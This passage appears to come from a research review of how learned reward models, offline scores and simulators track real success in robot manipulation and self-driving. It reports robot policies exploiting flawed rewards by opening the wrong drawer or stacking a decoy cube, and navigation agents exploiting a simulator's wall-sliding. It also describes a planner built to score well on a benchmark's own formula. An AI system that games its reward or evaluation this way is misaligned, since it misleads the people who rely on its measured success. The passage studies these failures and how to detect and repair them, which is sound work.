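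Gumbsch and colleagues reduced such errors by changing the instruction. A second model proposed new wordings, and they kept those that did better on a few recorded demonstrations. For the can, false successes fell to zero, although the first model now detected only 68.8 per cent of real successes. They weighted the search heavily towards avoiding false successes because these can reinforce the wrong behaviour. When a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot, the improved instruction led to about 20 per cent higher success than the original after around 100 episodes, and matched a hand-written success test.

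### A more accurate reward model helped real robots

Lee and colleagues trained their model, RoboReward, to give each finished attempt a score from 1 (no progress towards the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). Most public recordings of robots show successes, so the researchers had to create failures by changing the instruction paired with a video or cutting the video short. Training without these examples raised the average error of their 4-billion-parameter model on a human-checked benchmark from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

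Lee and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error of the 22 they tested, at 0.665 points, compared with 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. They then used both models as rewards for a real robot arm, and compared them with a person who marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

| Reward used in training | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
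|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. On the monkey task, the gap between 10 successes with RoboReward and 15 with human judgement could be chance, but the rise from 1 success to 10 is much harder to explain by chance. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained on it.

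Gumbsch and colleagues tried RoboReward as a reward for four simulated tasks, but it failed to produce a policy that solved any of them. When Liang and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter version on a real robot arm, it often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Their system ended an episode as soon as the reward model indicated success, so these errors cut attempts short and reinforced the wrong behaviour.

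On that task, success still rose from 20 per cent to 55 per cent with RoboReward and to 85 per cent with Robometer. On a task with two stages, success stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward and reached 70 per cent with Robometer. But a success rate doesn't measure what the robot does in failed attempts, so a policy can succeed more often while also learning to handle the wrong object more often.

### Opening the right drawer, and the wrong one

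In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on learned rewards. They classified each attempt using the simulator's record of every object, which the reward models did not receive. In the drawer task, the robot is instructed to open the middle drawer, and the upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. All other failures are grouped together, and in most of them the robot makes little progress.

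The policy was a diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test attempts and had wrong-object failures in another 14.1 per cent. Luo and colleagues trained copies of it using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the end of each attempt as the reward. As a control, they trained other copies with the same algorithm and number of attempts, but based the reward on the actual opening of the middle drawer.

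| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than training on the true reward (95 per cent interval 5.4 to 13.0). All five Robometer runs showed the increase, as did three more in a separate repetition. Only the reward differed from the control, so the reward caused the increase.

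The published recipe rewards progress at each step and treats the task as finished once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89 per cent of wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of real successes.

The rise in success also overstates the improvement. Across all eight runs on Robometer, success rose by 10.0 points, but in about half of the additional successes the robot had also pulled the upper drawer at least 20 mm further open. With the true reward, success rose by 14.5 points, and the robot did this in only about a quarter of the additional successes.

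Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second starting policy, one that had already been trained with learned rewards. They compared 2,560 pairs of attempts, each pair made from the same starting conditions before and after training on Robometer. Among attempts that had previously failed without disturbing the upper drawer much, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training had therefore replaced unproductive attempts with ones that opened either the right drawer or the wrong one.

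### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka Research 3 arm without further training. They built a full-size copy of the simulated scene and ran 120 trials each for the initial policy, three policies trained on Robometer and three trained on the true reward.

Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 per cent with the initial policy to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0 per cent after training on the true reward. Success also rose, from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and 20.0 per cent with the true reward. A team counting only successes would have seen an improvement with Robometer and missed the increase in wrong-object failures.

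The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a wide 95 per cent interval, from about 4 to 25 points. But the three Robometer policies each opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for each policy trained on the true reward.

### Why the reward model looked accurate

Before training on a reward model, engineers commonly check whether it scores successes higher than failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Robometer reached 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts in the drawer task, which looks good.

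The model's AUROC was only 0.539 for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures, which made up 72 of the 424 failures. For the other 352, it was 0.914. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures: 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Because most failures were easy to detect, the overall figure doesn't show that the model could hardly distinguish wrong-object failures from successes.

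To find the cause, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer's scores dropped almost to zero. But when it was to open the top drawer, videos of the robot opening the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.747) than videos of it opening the top one (0.602). The scores reflected the type of task but did not correctly reflect which drawer the instruction named.

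Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction. However, when the video and instruction come from different tasks, the type of action or the scene alone often reveals the mismatch. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

### Which outcomes become more common

A short calculation explains why two outcomes can grow together. Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀:

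E[r] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces a whole attempt τ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes one attempt slightly more likely, the objective changes at the rate

r(τ) − β log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] − β

At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every attempt, because otherwise moving probability from one attempt to another would raise the objective. It follows that log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] equals r(τ)/β plus a constant, or

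π(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let p₀(c) be the initial share of attempts with outcome c. Adding up all the attempts with this outcome gives its new share:

p(c) = p₀(c) × E₀[exp(r/β) | c] / E₀[exp(r/β)]

The averages E₀ are over the initial policy's attempts. When β is large, training pushes the policy only weakly, and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The new share is then approximately

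p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all attempts)/β]

An outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean. It doesn't have to score higher than success. In the drawer task, Robometer's overall mean was 0.32, and β = 2 gives these results:

| Outcome | Initial share | Mean score | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 19.9% |
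| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 64.0% |

The rule also implies that the effect of optimization depends on the starting policy. Suppose the three mean scores stayed the same but the policy succeeded in 90 per cent of its attempts, with the rest divided equally between the two kinds of failure. The overall mean would be about 0.62, slightly above the mean for wrong-object failures, so weak optimization would make those failures rarer.

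Luo and colleagues used the full formula to predict the size of the changes, choosing β to match the rise in reward from training. For the eight Robometer runs, it predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. They measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points. For a different reward, based on a classifier of successes, it predicted 33 points more success, about twice the increase they measured. The formula only reweights attempts that the initial policy already makes, but training can also create new behaviour.

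### What an outcome competes with

The comparison with all attempts works for the drawer task because opening the wrong drawer can replace any other outcome. In Luo and colleagues' second task, the arm has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lies nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so when the researchers swapped the two cubes, it usually stacked the other cube. The alternative to stacking the decoy was therefore stacking the red cube, so decoy stacks should become more common only if they score higher than red-cube stacks.

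When the decoy cube was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores for stacking a cube from the second position than from the first, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training on Robometer would increase decoy stacks when the decoy was in the second position. It raised them from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts, while training on the true reward eliminated them. When the target was in the second position and the decoy in the first, training on Robometer also eliminated decoy stacks.

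In a third arrangement, the decoy was again in the second position, but its colour varied between near-red and blue. Robometer gave stacks of the blue decoy very low scores, and the policy chose the same position whatever the decoy's colour. Scores were therefore higher on average for the target's position, so Luo and colleagues predicted no increase in decoy stacks. Training again eliminated them. Success reached 84 to 88 per cent in the two arrangements where decoy stacks did not increase.

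When the target was in the second position, comparing decoy stacks with all attempts would have given the wrong prediction. Decoy stacks there averaged 0.52, which was above the overall mean of 0.34 but below the 0.73 for correct stacks. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing which behaviours the policy can switch between.

### When success itself falls

When training pushes hard toward high reward, the highest scores matter more than the mean scores. Compare an attempt that scores 0.95 with one that scores 0.85. At β = 1, the weighting factor exp(r/β) is about 1.1 times as large for the first as for the second. At β = 0.02, it is about 150 times as large. The outcome with the most attempts at the very top of the score range then comes to dominate, even if it replaces successes.

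Luo and colleagues produced this effect by freezing the policy network and letting training choose only among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise, which lead the robot to behave differently. In two drawer runs with Robometer, training settled on the highest-scoring patterns. The table counts outcomes in 64 test attempts.

| | Success before | Success after | Wrong-object before | Wrong-object after |
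|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 12 | 4 | 8 | 54 |
| Second run | 10 | 4 | 14 | 53 |

The mean Robometer score more than doubled in both runs. The fall in success in the second run is small enough to be chance, but training on the true reward with the same 24 patterns reached 54 and 58 successes. The policy could therefore have done much better, but training on Robometer's scores steered it toward other behavior. These runs began from the second starting policy, whose wrong-object failures Robometer tended to rank above its successes. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts among 20,992 by that policy and its later versions, 13 were wrong-object failures.

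Someone watching the success rate would notice this second pattern, just as they would notice falling gold scores in language models. When optimization is weaker, the same fault in the reward goes unnoticed because the success rate is rising.

### A check before training

The rule uses only attempts by the initial policy, so a team can apply it before training. The team runs the policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another kind of failure, and scores all the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the other attempts, the rule predicts that training will make those failures more common.

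Luo and colleagues report nine predictions, seven made before training and two, for Robometer's own score on the drawer task, made afterwards. The first five rows below compare wrong-object failures with all attempts, and the last four compare decoy stacks with correct stacks. Two rows use a "re-rendered" version of Robometer's reward, in which the camera images show the objects the instruction doesn't name back in their original places.

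| Task and reward | Mean for wrong-object failures | Mean for competing attempts | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes (after training) | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes (after training) | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
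| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy second, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy first, Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, decoy of either colour second, Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy second, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were correct when judged against training on the true reward. This comparison also accounts for the small rise in the fifth row. In the restricted drawer runs with Robometer, the gap between the mean for wrong-object failures and the overall mean correlated at 0.80 with the later change in those failures. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated at only 0.10 with that change.

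The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, while a single training run took 5,040. If there is no simulator, a person can label that one batch by watching the videos. In videos of the initial policy running on the physical arm, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check also predicts an increase in these failures when it is run on real images.

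However, somebody has to think of the wrong-object failure beforehand. If a team had labelled attempts only as successes and failures, it would have had no separate mean for that failure to compare. The nine cases also cover only two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer task was tested on a physical robot. Those policies had all been trained in simulation, so the trials tested whether the behaviour carries over to a real arm, not whether training on a real arm would produce it.

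### Repairing the reward

If the check predicts an increase in wrong-object failures, training more gently only delays it, because these failures grew steadily as the policies moved away from their starting point. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score the same video received when the instruction named the upper drawer. The resulting score was worse because it ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

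Their fix removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After an attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its original position, leaves the robot and the named objects where they ended up, and renders the camera images again. Robometer then scores the new images. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened only the upper one, the new images show both drawers closed, so the attempt scores low.

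On the drawer task, training on these re-rendered scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and decoy stacks disappeared. On the physical arm, the repaired policies succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, down from 24.2 per cent. When Luo and colleagues re-rendered the images without moving any objects back, wrong-object failures still increased, so the improvement came from resetting the objects.

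Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. The initial policy had moved another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The re-rendering repair requires a simulator that can return objects to their earlier positions, so it can't be used in this form to train a real arm. Luo and colleagues also trained a separate success classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts. In training from the second starting policy, multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier did just as well without Robometer, so the benefit came from the labels, which someone would have to supply for a real robot.

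## Do offline scores and simulators track success on the real machine?

Teams that can't test every policy on the real machine choose between policies using a substitute score: error on recorded data, the agent's own value estimate, or success rate in a simulator. This score may track success poorly even when nothing has optimised for it, or it may track success reasonably well until a training algorithm or an engineer exploits its errors.

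### Validation loss on a real arm

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports that in the 2021 robomimic study, which compared methods for learning from recorded human demonstrations, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100 per cent worse than the best checkpoint. Cowling measured how validation loss relates to success on a real arm for four newer kinds of policy. All four learn by imitation, without a reward, and none of them trains on the held-out recordings, so any mismatch between their held-out scores and their success is poor tracking, not reward hacking.

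The task was to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations, set 25 aside for validation, and trained policies on between 12 and 200 of the others. The resulting 82 checkpoints made 930 attempts on the arm. The four kinds of policy have different training losses, so Cowling also calculated an action error, the average gap between the joint positions a policy outputs and those the demonstrator commanded.

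Within each kind of policy, checkpoints with a lower action error succeeded more often. But training on more demonstrations both lowers the error and raises success, so Cowling simulated the correlation that would appear if success depended only on the number of demonstrations. In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean that a lower error always goes with more success. ACT is a network that predicts a series of movements directly, while SmolVLA and π0.5 build on large pretrained models. "Trimmed" means Cowling cut the idle moments from the start of each demonstration.

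| Policy | Correlation of action error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations | Among checkpoints with equal numbers of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The action error therefore predicted success about as well as simply counting the demonstrations. The last column is weaker evidence because most checkpoints had only ten attempts, so chance accounts for much of the difference between them.

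Across the different kinds of policy, higher action error went with more success at 200 demonstrations, with a correlation of +0.90. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. With only five entries to rank, a correlation this high would occur by chance about once in 24 times. The comparison is also uneven, because Cowling scored ACT's predictions 100 steps ahead and Diffusion Policy's only 24, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts.

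SmolVLA and π0.5 provide a fairer comparison because Cowling scored both over 50 steps. At 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost identical, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts and π0.5 in 73 per cent. Two policies with nearly the same offline error can therefore differ greatly on the robot, though this pair is weak evidence for an inverted ranking.

### The arm that never starts

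Nearly all of the difference in success rate between SmolVLA and π0.5 came from attempts in which the arm never left its resting position. This happened in 47 per cent of SmolVLA's attempts and 96 per cent of untrimmed Diffusion Policy's, but never with ACT or π0.5. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded 71 per cent of the time, close to π0.5's 73 per cent.

Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Cowling's held-out recordings average about 535 frames. Suppose the arm is idle for the first 30. A policy that stays still whenever the arm is at rest will match the demonstrator on those frames and err only around the moment the demonstrator starts moving. After that, the recording shows the arm in motion regardless of what the policy predicted, so the policy can score well again. On the real robot, the arm never starts moving, so the camera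 keeps showing an arm at rest and the policy keeps outputting no movement.

Cutting the idle moments from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. The trimmed policies' validation scores looked slightly worse, although the two sets of scores come from different frames. Cowling also tested the robot in a dimmer room than the one in the recordings. Under brighter light, Diffusion Policy trained on the untrimmed data started in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2 of 50. A validation set recorded under the same conditions as the training set would miss the lighting problem too.

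Among attempts in which the robot started, SmolVLA's action error predicted success well, with a correlation of −0.81. Cowling therefore recommends using real trials to report both how often the robot starts and how often it succeeds once it has started. The study covers one task on one arm, so its percentages may not carry over to other robots.

### A loss that rises while the actions improve

For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss poorly tracked even how the policy's actions changed during training. These policies learn to repair demonstrations that the training program has added noise to, and the loss measures how well they do this at every level of noise. During training, Diffusion Policy's validation loss rose to between about three and five times its first recorded value. With 200 demonstrations, the error in the actions it finally produced fell by up to 29 per cent over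 the same period.

Cowling's explanation is that long training on a fixed set of demonstrations teaches the network to pull any noisy input towards an action it has already seen. On an unfamiliar recording, many of these corrections are confidently wrong, so the loss rises. But the robot uses only the result of the full sequence of corrections, which is a familiar action that suits the situation better as training continues.

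Engineers often stop training when validation loss starts to rise. Stopping then would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run a tenth of the way through, when the action error was up to 41 per cent higher than at the end. Cowling considers action error a sound way to decide when to stop, but tested only the final checkpoints on the robot, so it's unknown whether success also rose as the error fell.

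### Open-loop and closed-loop driving

Developers of self-driving cars have studied this mismatch for longer. In an open-loop test, software receives a recording of a human driving and predicts what the driver did next. Its prediction has no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the software controls the car, usually in a simulator, so its actions affect the situations that follow.

Suppose one car always heads 1 degree too far left, while another alternates between 1 degree too far left and 1 degree too far right. Both have the same average error in an open-loop test, but after 100 metres the first car is about 1.7 metres off course and the second is roughly where it should be.

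For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved each at several stages of training. They compared each saved version's steering error on recordings with its success in reaching destinations in an unfamiliar town. Two of the networks had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them.

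The correlation depended on the validation data. It was 0.39 with recordings from a single forward-facing camera, 0.54 when the recordings included disturbances from which the driver had to recover, and 0.77 when they included views from cameras facing 30 degrees to either side. These side views resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off course. The correlations cover only the half of the checkpoints with the lowest errors. Leaving out the worst checkpoints tends to weaken a correlation, but it matches the choice engineers face between reasonably good candidates.

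Changing the formula also raised the single-camera correlation, to 0.64. The new measure was the share of frames on which the steering was clearly wrong, relative to how sharply the driver was turning. The best driver scored best on this measure in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 6 for the usual squared error. Adding up errors over successive frames did not help, even though it should catch the steady drift in the example above.

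### A better driver with a worse score

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a negative relationship between open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules in 15-second simulations. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The IDM planner uses a formula more than 20 years old to follow the middle of the lane and keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Dauner and colleagues built the three PDM planners.

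| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 77 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's own drive | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, even though it received no information about other vehicles. Its only inputs were the middle of the planned lane and the car's own recent motion. Those inputs often suffice to predict a human driver's path, but not to avoid a collision.

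An open-loop score is easy to raise without changing the driving, as PDM-Hybrid shows. The simulated car executes only the first two seconds of a plan. Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Hybrid by adding to PDM-Closed a learned correction that changes only the rest of the plan. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop score stayed at 92. The team did this openly because the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which they won, rewarded both scores. The open-loop score had already tracked driving poorly before they optimised it.

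The closed-loop score is also a proxy. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because the simulated traffic follows a similar formula. That can't explain the whole gap between IDM and PDM-Open, since IDM still scored 76 to PDM-Open's 50 when the other cars replayed their recorded paths. PDM-Closed generates 15 possible paths and picks the best using a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's own, so its score of 92 is partly a result of optimising for the test.

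### Newer driving scores

Simple error measures have not done better in more realistic tests. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) compared 82 driving models on longer CARLA routes with more complex traffic. They measured success with a driving score that combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The correlation with success fell from 0.64 in the 2018 study to 0.56 for the relative steering measure, and from 0.65 to 0.22 for another of that study's better measures.

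Aich and colleagues proposed giving more weight to errors when the model is uncertain. They estimate uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs vary. This raised the correlation to 0.69, or 0.80 when they used several separately trained models instead. The new measure correlated best with performance in short tests with a small real vehicle, but plain action error predicted the driving score better on longer real routes.

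The NAVSIM benchmark instead simulates four seconds of driving from each recorded scene, while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, and scores collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gathered published results for eight methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and closed-loop driving performance in the CARLA simulator. They found no significant correlation among seven methods for the older measure, distance from the human driver's path, and the method with the smallest distance had the second-worst closed-loop performance.

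Eight published methods are a small sample, and Aich and colleagues had found that the NAVSIM score correlated less well with driving in CARLA than their own measure did. One of the eight, a planner called SafeDrive, was an exception, ranking third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to excessive caution and penalties for driving slowly. Their own figures make this doubtful, because SafeDrive scored higher for progress than two of the planners that overtook it in the ranking, and the closed-loop results they used come from a version of the test that records slow driving separately.

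### Why value estimates come out too high

Some reinforcement learning agents produce a score of their own, an estimate of the return they expect to earn. In Q-learning, the agent estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After an action that brings a reward r and leads to state s′, it moves its estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the new state. Taking the maximum favours actions whose values the agent has overestimated. This is the same selection on noise that inflates the measured result of the best of 100 checkpoints, except that here the inflated number becomes the target for further training.

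van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, work out the size of the effect in a simple case. Suppose all m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the largest is too high by an average of (m − 1)/(m + 1). With two actions that is 0.33, and with ten it is 0.82.

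The inflation can then accumulate from state to state. Suppose every estimate is already too high by b, and that taking the maximum adds a further δ each time. The target is then too high by γ(b + δ). The estimates stop rising when b = γ(b + δ), which gives

b = γδ / (1 − γ)

With δ = 0.82 and γ = 0.99, b is about 81, or roughly 100 times the error from a single maximum. If the inflation were the same everywhere, the agent would still choose the right actions. In practice, the inflation varies between states and actions, and the agent learns to favor the ones it has overestimated most.

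Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on DQN, an agent that had learned to play 49 Atari games using a neural network to estimate value. They compared its predicted returns with the returns it earned and found overestimates in all 49 games. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its value estimates rose. In those games, anyone who chose a checkpoint by its predicted value would have tended to pick a later, worse one.

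To reduce overestimation, Double DQN uses one network to choose the best next action and an older copy to estimate that action's value. If the two networks' errors were independent, the estimate would be too low as often as too high. With no other change to the training, the fall in scores largely disappeared, which is good evidence that overestimation had caused it. The final score rose from 6,012 to 15,150 in Asterix and from 3,393 to 5,204 in Wizard of Wor.

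Overestimation doesn't always hurt performance. DQN played Pong almost perfectly despite slightly overestimating its returns, and in some games, such as Centipede, Double DQN scored lower than DQN. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) report that overestimation persists in Double DQN because it relies on an older copy of the same network, which shares many of its errors. They trained two value functions that are more fully separate. This method reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 games.

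### Sliding along walls

A simulator can track reality poorly and also contain faults that agents learn to exploit. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) found both problems in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. The researchers scanned a laboratory room in three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, then ran nine navigation policies in the real room and in the simulated copy. The 405 attempts on a wheeled robot took about 40 hours, while the same tests took less than a minute in simulation.

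With the settings of a 2019 public competition, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. One cause was that a simulated robot in Habitat slid along a wall after hitting it, whereas the real robot stopped on contact.

Some policies had learned to use this by driving into an obstacle at an angle, so that they slid around it and cut the corner. Habitat also measured the distance travelled in each move as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through a wall. An agent's measured route could therefore be shorter than the shortest possible one.

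Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and looked for the simulator settings that best matched the real results. Path efficiency in the table rewards reaching the goal by a short route.

| | Competition settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

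They chose these settings from 22 combinations using the same nine policies and the same room, so the agreement would probably be somewhat lower with other policies or rooms. Adding random errors to the simulated robot's movements should have made the simulation more realistic, but it lowered the correlation, possibly because the published noise model they used didn't match their robot.

Their results also give a rough idea of how much of the problem came from policies exploiting sliding. Only three of the nine policies had trained with sliding on. When Kadian and colleagues turned it off in a separate set of scanned buildings, path efficiency, scored from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.27 for those three and 0.17 for the other six. The original test therefore overstated every policy's performance, and training with sliding on appears to have added to the error. The two groups also trained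 with different amounts of movement noise, which may account for some of the difference.

In the real room, the three policies trained with sliding scored between 0.58 and 0.64, near the middle of the full range of 0.33 to 0.74. Relying on sliding may have hurt them less there than in cluttered buildings. Sliding is still on by default in Habitat. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) examined several published codebases and found one that had left sliding on for both training and testing.

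### Simulators for general-purpose robot policies

For robot arms, how well simulated results match real ones also depends on how closely the simulator copies the real set-up. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared results on four real tasks with results from two simulations. On a standard benchmark, the correlation with real results was −0.475, so policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robot. In simulations built to mirror the real experiments, the correlation was 0.895.

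A general-purpose policy may have to work in many workplaces, and building an exact simulated copy of each is expensive. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) reduced the main differences in control and appearance without fully copying each scene, and found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance over more than 1,500 paired attempts. But Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, tested newer general-purpose policies and found that performance in existing simulators correlated poorly with real performance.

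*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that had learned only from real recordings and so had no chance to exploit the simulator during training. Each policy made ten attempts at each of 120 simulated household tasks. Four of the policies also had ratings from RoboArena, a programme of real-world tests, and the simulated and real-world results ranked these four in the same order. Unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in 24. The two lowest-ranked policies succeeded in only 5.0 and 3.4 per cent of simulated attempts, so their order rests on a small difference. The scores themselves matched less closely than the rankings, with a correlation of 0.68.

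### Testing a policy inside a learned world model

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. To evaluate a policy, an engineer gives the model a starting image and lets the policy choose an action. The model generates the next images, the policy chooses another action based on them, and the process repeats. A person or another model then watches the generated video and judges whether the robot succeeded. This avoids building a simulator by hand, but the test depends on generated video that may show things that would not happen in reality.

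The best recent correlations between simulated and real results look strong. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between success rates inside its world model and on real robots, over 12 combinations of policy and task. Two other world models scored 0.33 and 0.67 on the same comparison. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), the average correlation over four real tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.89 when the world model was also trained on information about the physical state of the scene.

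*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six general-purpose policies, each evaluated on the same 90 real sessions, with GPT-5 judging the generated videos. That test was easier in one respect, because the world model received the complete series of actions from each session and the policy never had to respond to the generated images. An error in an image could affect GPT-5's verdict but not the policy's actions. As with open-loop driving tests, the result doesn't show how the world model would do with a policy in control.

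World models often make tasks look easier than they are. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did this, although the comparison used only five real attempts per policy and task. In *DreamTrue* (2026), earlier models showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had failed, and they overestimated weak policies the most. *DreamTrue* used a conventional simulator as its ground truth, so its improvement over those models hasn't been shown on a real robot.

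A high correlation can hide this optimism. *ProWorld* reports best-fit lines for its predictions before and after adding failed attempts to its training data. The table uses these lines to show the predicted success rate at three real success rates.

| Real success rate | Predicted, without failures in training | Predicted, with failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
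| 100% | 94% | 93% |

The correlation rose only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.95, while the prediction for a policy that never succeeds fell by about 8 points. A team could use either version to rank its policies, but it would have to correct for the remaining error to know whether a policy works at all.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models on two real tasks, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes. Which model was most accurate depended on the task and on whether the researchers were measuring the type of failure or the stage at which it occurred.

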